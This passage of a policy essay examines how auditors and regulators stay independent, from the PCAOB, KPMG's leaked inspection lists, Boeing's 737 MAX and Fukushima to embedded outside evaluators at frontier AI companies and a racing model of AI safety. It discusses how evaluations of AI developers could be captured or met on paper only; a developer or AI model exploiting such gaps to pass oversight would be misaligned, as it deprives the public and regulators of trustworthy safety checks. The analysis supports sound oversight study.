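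Neither the factory nor its customers had much to gain from a failed inspection, because the factory needed a certificate to win orders and the customers wanted reassurance without delayed deliveries. Clothing brands took a different approach in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. They signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions and paid for independent engineers to look for hazards. The engineers found more than 80,000 hazards in the first 1,100 or so factories they inspected.

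Technology companies face a similar problem with security certificates. Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, an auditor's opinion on how the supplier protects data, or for a certificate under the security standard ISO 27001. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused the startup Delve of faking evidence for such reports and writing conclusions that its partner audit firms approved without proper checks (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarity of its reports to standard industry templates.

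Several of Delve's clients announced moves to rival platforms. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post from another compliance vendor, the startup investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme. Delve's reputation suffered quickly once it was accused, whether or not the accusations were true. But they came from an anonymous whistleblower, not from the customers who had relied on the certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable.

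### An inspector for auditors

After Enron, Congress stopped relying on reputation alone. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation. It registers the auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work, and can fine them or ban them from auditing those companies.

A compulsory fee on listed companies and broker-dealers funds the PCAOB. The SEC must approve both the fee and the budget, as its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains. For 2026, listed companies owe $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. No audit firm can avoid a strict inspection by choosing another inspector. But the SEC appoints the board's five members and, since a Supreme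 Court ruling in 2010, can dismiss them without giving a reason.

Each year, inspectors visit every audit firm with more than 100 listed clients, and they visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They check a sample of finished audits, mostly ones they consider risky, to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board must publish a report on each inspection, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

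The effect of these inspections is hard to measure within the United States because they cover every auditor of a listed company. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, therefore compared auditors abroad whose clients list shares in the United States, since some governments did not let American inspectors in. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often than those it could not that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

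Lamoreaux found no difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began, and the benefit appeared even in countries with their own audit regulator. Countries that refused inspections could still have changed in other ways, but other studies also found improvements. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (2017), Fung, Raman and Zhu studied clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. After an auditor's first inspection, its audits of these companies also improved, although American inspectors had no authority over those audits.

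Investors also seem to have found companies' accounts more believable after inspections began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies for which inspections began at different times, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profits once inspections had started. The economic benefits are less clear. Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, found that inspections improved foreign companies' accounts, but did not find that better accounts alone changed how those companies raised or invested money.

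Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff found that foreign auditors gained market share after the PCAOB published inspection reports on them, according to Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB’s Effect on Auditor Market Share*. Inspection can therefore strengthen reputation, because clients can reward careful auditors only if they can recognise them.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

When an inspector checks only a sample of audits, it is important that auditors not know in advance which ones. KPMG had done badly in the PCAOB's inspections, and from 2015 it hired former PCAOB employees. According to an SEC order whose facts KPMG admitted, some of them brought or obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to check. A PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG leaked some of the information.

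KPMG staff then reviewed audits on the lists and revised some of the paperwork after KPMG had issued its opinions. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner learned of a leak and reported it. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The leak reduced p for every audit not on the lists, since KPMG knew inspectors would not look at it. It also made the published results misleading, because the audits on the lists no longer represented KPMG's ordinary work. The episode supports the case for inspection in one respect, because KPMG would not have taken such risks to improve its results unless those results mattered to it.

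### From abolition to a new board

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have given the PCAOB's duties to the SEC. Flook (2025) reports in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* that the bill would also have barred the SEC from collecting the fee that funds those duties. The SEC had set aside up to $100 million for the work, about a quarter of the PCAOB's budget. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority, which in practice blocked it.

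The SEC could change the board without a new law. Its chair, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to leave in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members to the five-person board. CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026) notes that two of the members the SEC replaced had terms running until October 2026 and October 2027. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY partner.

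The SEC also approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% lower than in 2025. Atkins called the cut "a crucial check on the considerable authority" that the PCAOB holds over audit firms, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’* reports that funding fell by $6 million for inspections and $4 million for enforcement.

The new board has since proposed dropping a requirement for the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. But it still inspects and punishes auditors. In November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Bramwell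 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

Penalties fell by half in 2025, to $17.6 million, but JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) notes that this was still above the average for 2020 to 2024. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, using figures from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

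| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the four largest firms improved so much in a single year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the chance that luck explains EY's improvement at one in 6,000. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. In 2025 the board dated all four firms' reports the same day, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for EY. Kramer suspects that the board or, less likely, the SEC removed some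 of the inspectors' findings.

He admits this is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The combined rate for the four firms was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% is less surprising than the recent trend suggests. Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, so a change in their choices could also have lowered the rates.

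There is good evidence, by Carpenter and Moss's test, that policy moved towards the audit firms' interests, but little evidence that the firms caused the shift. The inspection results cannot settle the question because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret. Kramer suggests that clients' audit committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final reports, and that Congress investigate.

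### Britain's unfinished reform

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), came under similar pressure after the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018. KPMG had audited Carillion for 19 years. The government asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to review the FRC. In December 2018 he called the FRC a "ramshackle house" and criticised its reliance on voluntary funding and its weak legal powers. He recommended replacing it with a statutory regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, funded by a compulsory levy.

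The FRC did become tougher in the meantime. In 2022 a tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million because its staff had misled the FRC's inspectors about audits of Carillion and another company, partly with documents they had created for the inspection. The following year the FRC fined KPMG £21 million for the Carillion audits themselves. Like the American leak, the false documents show that an inspector cannot rely on the paperwork an auditor chooses to provide.

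The new authority was never created. City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms* reports that a Conservative government shelved the plan in 2023 to focus on growth and competitiveness. Labour revived it, then abandoned the bill on 20 January 2026 because of the cost to large companies. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Update on the Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill* mentions "intense lobbying", but ministers had their own reason to want faster growth.

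ICAEW (2026), the accountants' professional body, regretted the decision but said that audit quality was "vastly improved" since 2018. It represents the profession that the regulator inspects, so it is not a neutral judge. The government still promises to give the FRC a proper legal basis, but Accountancy Age's *Audit reform takes another rain check* reports that it has not given a date. The benefits of reform become harder to see as the memory of a scandal fades, while the costs remain obvious.

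### Inspecting AI auditors

AI auditors will have far fewer clients than the large accounting firms. If an auditor has six developers as clients and would lose the other five if caught being lenient with one, leniency still pays when the chance of being caught is below 20%. Mathis and colleagues' model suggests that an auditor with plenty of other income would be more careful. A large cybersecurity or accounting firm would have that income, but it would be more careful only if its other clients would leave over a bad AI audit. Andersen's clients did not leave after the Waste Management scandal.

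If an inspector of AI auditors repeated a random share of the tests in every audit, it would have to keep its choice of tests secret to avoid a leak like the one to KPMG. It should also work from the original test results, because an auditor could tidy its paperwork in advance.

The public would also learn little from published deficiency rates. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the four largest firms, which is enough to distinguish a large change from chance. If there were only six audits in total, one bad audit would raise the rate by 17 percentage points. The inspector should instead publish the reasons for its findings, with commercial secrets removed, and disclose any finding that its board or a minister overruled.

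Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" is modeled on the PCAOB and could share its weakness. The PCAOB's compulsory fee protected it from individual audit firms, but not from the officials who approve its budget and choose its board. A state that creates an inspector for AI auditors could set the fee in law for several years and require a stated cause for dismissing a board member.

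## Whether overseers can use industry's knowledge and people and stay independent

AI auditors and any body that inspects them would need staff who understand frontier models. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Some of the experts now outside those companies will probably join them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers, two of whom had joined frontier developers by the time it appeared in November. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who studied how health agencies stay independent, had gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who proposed competing private certifiers, had gone to OpenAI.

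An overseer that avoids people from industry may not understand what it is checking. If it relies on them, it may come to see the product as its makers do, or its staff may hesitate to offend a future employer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long used aircraft makers' own engineers to check designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Until 2009 the FAA appointed these engineers at Boeing, and they reported to the FAA. Then Boeing began to choose them, and they reported to Boeing managers. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

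Boeing's "authorised representatives" reviewed designs, approved test plans, watched tests and decided whether the results met federal rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that the FAA first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could make its nose pitch up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA learned too little about it:

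1. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this result.
2. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative accepted the plan.
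3. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS stronger. It could now act at low speed and move the stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Some FAA flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not.
4. The same month, a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials responsible for training agreed, believing that it was still the weaker version.
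5. Also in 2016, an authorised representative asked colleagues about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensors. As BJTonline reports, the concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate changes in the design.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX's pilots needed simulator training.

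MCAS relied on one of two sensors on the outside of the aircraft. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an 18-month investigation in which the committee's Democratic staff collected about 600,000 pages of records. It blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributes to regulatory capture. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also documented two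 cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, one over rudder cable protection on the MAX and the other over lightning protection on the 787.

Those two cases are the best evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because Boeing acted and the FAA's decisions then moved in Boeing's favour. The secrecy about MCAS is weaker evidence, because a company can deceive an agency that it has not captured. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury acquitted one of them of fraud the next year. The deception would have been harder if the engineers who knew about the problem had reported directly to the FAA.

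In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each new authorised representative, gives these engineers FAA advisers to consult, and makes it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate checks of certain new critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

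The FAA separately changed what Boeing could do. An airworthiness certificate, which appears several times in the table, clears an individual aircraft to fly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | FAA takes over issuing all certificates for new 737 MAXs |
| February 2022 | FAA does the same for the larger 787 |
| May 2022 | FAA renews Boeing's wider delegation for three years instead of five |
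| January 2024 | After a panel blows out of a MAX in flight, FAA caps production at 38 a month |
| May 2025 | FAA renews the wider delegation for another three years |
| September 2025 | FAA lets Boeing issue some certificates for both models again, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | FAA raises the production cap to 42 a month |

Boeing therefore kept most of its delegated design work throughout. Having Boeing and inspectors clear aircraft in alternate weeks is a sensible way to return authority, since inspectors can compare the aircraft Boeing clears with those they clear themselves. But in February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's structure left room for retaliation against authorised representatives who raised concerns. Despite new legal protections, not everyone yet believed it was safe to speak up.

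### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator kept its formal authority but depended on the utilities for knowledge. It belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The ministry moved its staff between unrelated posts every few years, and few stayed long enough to become experts.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former government science adviser. In July 2012 the commission concluded that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

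The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since at least 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's grounds could cut all power. The regulator did not order TEPCO to fix the problem. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea, but it did not give the regulator that figure until four days before the disaster. In the early 1990s, when officials considered whether plants should prepare for long power failures, they asked the utilities to help draft the explanation of why this was unnecessary.

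The commission also described how the utilities' trade association had lobbied to delay or soften new safety rules. Japan is a stronger case of capture than Boeing because the industry worked for years to influence the rules themselves. Japan's experience also shows the danger of keeping industry experts at a distance without training others. Even regulators who have never worked for a company, and don't hope to, may accept its calculations if they cannot check them.

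In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the economy ministry. A "no-return rule" restricts the authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, so their careers depend less on pleasing those ministries.

### Favours and showing off

Economists have two opposing hypotheses about officials who hope to work for the industry they regulate. These officials might do favours for a future employer, or they might be strict to show their skill. A bank that wants to find the flaws in its own loans may prefer to hire the examiner who found the most flaws elsewhere. Under the first hypothesis, a future salary counts towards F, the gain that a lenient report protects in the earlier calculation for paid auditors, even when the official takes no fee.

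David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used public CVs to follow American bank regulators' careers. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and even more people joined the regulators at those times. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more should have left when enforcement was weak. Lucca and colleagues think the pattern fits "regulatory schooling", in which people become valuable to banks by learning the rules. In that case, officials gain from making rules complicated, which is also a danger. The study tracks whole groups of workers, so it could miss an individual examiner's favour to a particular bank.

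*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) used the decisions of individual US patent examiners to test whether they favoured firms that later hired them. Examiners had granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to their future employers than would otherwise be expected. If an examiner normally approved 60 of 100 applications, this would mean approving about 68 to 71 from a future employer. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests the patents were worse.

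The study is strong evidence that some officials do favours for future employers. Examiners may have joined firms whose work they already admired, but admiration alone would not explain why the effect grew when firms had vacancies.

Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found more support for showing off. Among Moody's analysts who rated structured securities, those who later moved to investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time, except on the small share of securities that their future employer had underwritten. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) compared different agencies' ratings of the same companies and found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join, but not those of other companies they covered.

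Both hypotheses can therefore be true of the same person. An analyst who rates hundreds of securities can impress the whole market with accurate work and still be generous to one bank. An AI evaluator has fewer chances to do this. Only a few companies train frontier models, so any that the evaluator examines could also be their next employer, and the exception in Kempf's study could cover most of their work.

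### Cultural capture and inspectors on site

An overseer can also adopt an industry's outlook without wanting a job there. James Kwak's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book describes three ways this cultural capture happens. Regulators tend to accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people whose status they admire, and people they know. All three applied to many bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis, who had often attended the same universities as bankers and shared their faith in markets.

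Kwak's account is plausible but hard to test, because regulators also agree with an industry when the industry is right. An official who accepts a bank's view of a loan might have been persuaded by the bank's evidence or by social ties to its staff. The clearest warning sign of capture is that officials repeatedly see problems, do nothing, and later cannot explain why.

The New York branch of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, found something similar in 2009 when it reviewed why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, led the review and interviewed about two dozen people. They described supervisors who deferred to banks, looked for consensus and feared contradicting their managers. One said he had seen capture set in "within three weeks" among examiners stationed in a bank.

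The interviews took place after the crisis, when it was easy to blame a timid culture, but complaints continued. Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings before the New York Fed fired her in 2012. In the recordings, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in 2014, colleagues discuss how gently to raise concerns. The New York Fed denied firing her for her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

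Nuclear inspectors face similar temptations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at most operating plants, where they can enter any area and talk to any worker. They often live nearby for years. To keep them objective, the NRC limits each inspector to seven years at one site and sends managers to check their work. Specialist teams from regional offices also carry out many of the inspections, and the industry runs its own peer reviews.

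Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole as large as a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The hole had been growing for years while resident inspectors worked there. No one has shown that seven years is the right limit on an inspector's time at one plant. The limit balances the year or more an inspector needs to learn a plant against the risk of becoming too friendly with its staff.

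Japan's ministry and the NRC both rotate staff, but the NRC's rotation preserves more expertise. An inspector who moves from one American reactor to another can still use most of what they know, whereas a Japanese official might arrive from a post in trade policy.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier AI company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wants them to verify safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how companies train them. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its competitors.

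Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but Amodei promised not to redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

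Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports warnings from two critics that the plan could fail. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, predicted that evaluators would join the staff for Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their new friends. But Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators who question a company's staff every day will almost inevitably get to know them.

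Edwards and Chiodo also objected to the redactions. Edwards expects political and commercial motives to determine what is redacted. Chiodo thinks a company that, in its first proposal, reserves the right to withhold information has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting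 confidential information that could help other developers.

That reason may be sincere, and METR had the right to disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence. But readers cannot check those conclusions. They have to trust that METR interpreted the evidence well, and METR admits that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement without publishing trade secrets, much as back-checks tested auditors in Gujarat.

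METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that the company had set for itself. This is modest evidence against capture. The disagreement did not stop Anthropic from doing anything, and METR published the review only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, though the two had already worked together for a year.

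OpenAI has been slower to give outside evaluators access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Without a law, each company decides how much access an evaluator gets.

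### The ties between evaluators and developers

Critics doubt METR was independent even before it had desks at Anthropic. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left the company to work at METR.

Gyges adds that METR has worked from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff. METR itself disclosed this, as well as some employees' "strong social ties" to people at the companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, because accountants should not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because they work for the government and a bank cannot throw them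 out. METR has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. METR also says it accepts no money from frontier developers. According to its website, its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. In defence of such ties, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluate models.

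Nobody has shown that any of these relationships changed a finding. The timing of Christiano's appointment answers a charge that his role at OpenAI influenced the investigation, but not the broader worry that investigators and the people they investigate belong to one social circle, the channel Kwak describes. Disclosing such relationships helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator less reluctant to hurt a friend's career.

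The problem extends beyond METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to names and funders that recur among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In September the forum had published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which said that embedded evaluators should not belong to a frontier company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings.

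The forum also has a longer standard for independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a man evaluates a company where his sister works, and during the evaluation she offers him a job there at four times his salary. The studies of patent examiners and rating analysts suggest that this gap is serious, because both found that people favoured their future employers.

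A large firm from outside the field would have fewer friends at the developers, but it may do more business with them. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In December 2025 the two had also announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore earns money when Anthropic's models sell, which is hard to reconcile with the forum's condition about other significant business, even if its evaluators have no personal ties to Anthropic.

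### Rules for a small pool of experts

Cooling-off periods are the most direct response to the evidence on future employers. Since 2005, senior American bank examiners have had to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they recently supervised. A similar rule bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

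The same rule would do more harm in AI because so few people can do the work. Suppose there are 300 full-time safety testers, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and 90 of them worked for one of six developers in the past two years, 15 at each. A rule barring all 90 from evaluating any developer would remove 30% of the pool, while a rule barring them only from evaluating a former employer would remove 15 people, or 5%, from any one audit. The narrower rule would prevent the clearest conflicts of interest and keep many more testers available, though it would do little about friendships across the industry.

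Banning evaluators from leaving to work for a developer may also discourage good people from becoming evaluators. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators' careers in government were getting shorter, especially for the better educated. A public body could pay evaluators during the year they have to wait. If 40 people left each year, paying them $250,000 each would cost $10 million. At a minimum, evaluators should have to report any job talks with a developer they are assessing and step aside at once. This would close the gap in Bak-Coleman's example without reducing the number of available evaluators for long.

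Rotating evaluators between developers, rather than out of the field, could help against cultural capture. An evaluator might spend two or three years at one company and overlap with a replacement to pass on what they had learned. AI companies would resist this more than nuclear utilities do, because an evaluator who arrives from a competitor may know how that competitor trains its models. An easier option is to keep the people who write the final judgement away from the company's offices. They would rely on embedded colleagues for facts but would not form the same friendships with company staff. The NRC has a similar arrangement, in which regional specialists support resident inspectors.

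Higher public pay would let governments keep some experts. American bank regulators already have pay scales above the normal federal scale, because Congress recognised in 1989 that they were losing staff to banks. Governments cannot match the shares that frontier developers offer, so they should not expect to hire enough people to examine every model in depth. They would need enough experts to question an evaluator's report and notice what is missing. The FAA's office at Boeing was too small to do this for the 1,500 engineers acting on the agency's behalf, and Japan's nuclear regulator lacked the knowledge to do it.

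A government could also protect evaluators who work for private organisations. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for AI legislation. If such a law let only the regulator remove an evaluator, developers could no longer threaten to end an unfriendly evaluator's access. The law should also require evaluators to report serious dangers directly to the regulator, without redactions, because Boeing's authorised representatives raised some of the right concerns with Boeing rather than the regulator.

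## Whether firms meet standards in substance or on paper

Even when an evaluator is expert and independent, a company may find a way to meet the standard without reducing the danger. Competition makes this more likely. Suppose a law requires AI developers to do "adequate testing" before they release a model, and one company takes this to mean two months of tests while another takes it to mean two weeks. If auditors accept both, the second company can release its model about six weeks earlier, and the first has a reason to shorten its tests next time.

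### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far this pressure could go in a race to build the first very powerful AI. The journal AI & Society published the article in 2016. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot of ground by cutting corners.
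- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

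In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

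| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Precautions (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the first row, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks.

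The model has no regulator, auditor or customers, so nobody checks a team's precautions. Each team chooses only once, so it cannot respond if a rival slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a pause to a full race, while safety research advances. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or holding back can sustain itself. Faster safety progress favours holding back but does not rule out a race.

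When a firm can respond to its rival, information can help because the firm needs to know whether the rival has really slowed down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep holding back together.

In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if each player must be always safe or always unsafe, cutting corners is the only stable outcome when the maximum risk of losing everything is below about 51%, and safety is the only one above about 92%. In between, each player does best by doing what the other does. A trustworthy audit could help in that range by showing each company that the other is being careful, but an audit that companies can pass through paperwork alone would not, because each would know that the other's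 pass was weak evidence of safety.

### Volkswagen's test and the road

EU limits on car emissions are an example of a standard that firms met on paper. Until 2017, the EU tested new models in a laboratory with a fixed 20-minute drive on rollers, at an average of 34 kilometres per hour. Carmakers knew every detail of the test in advance, and some prepared their cars for it by adjusting the brakes, choosing particular tyres or disabling the alternator, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

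Volkswagen installed software, known as a defeat device, that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and turned its emissions controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, and the car gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking American emissions limits, and the company admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the device.

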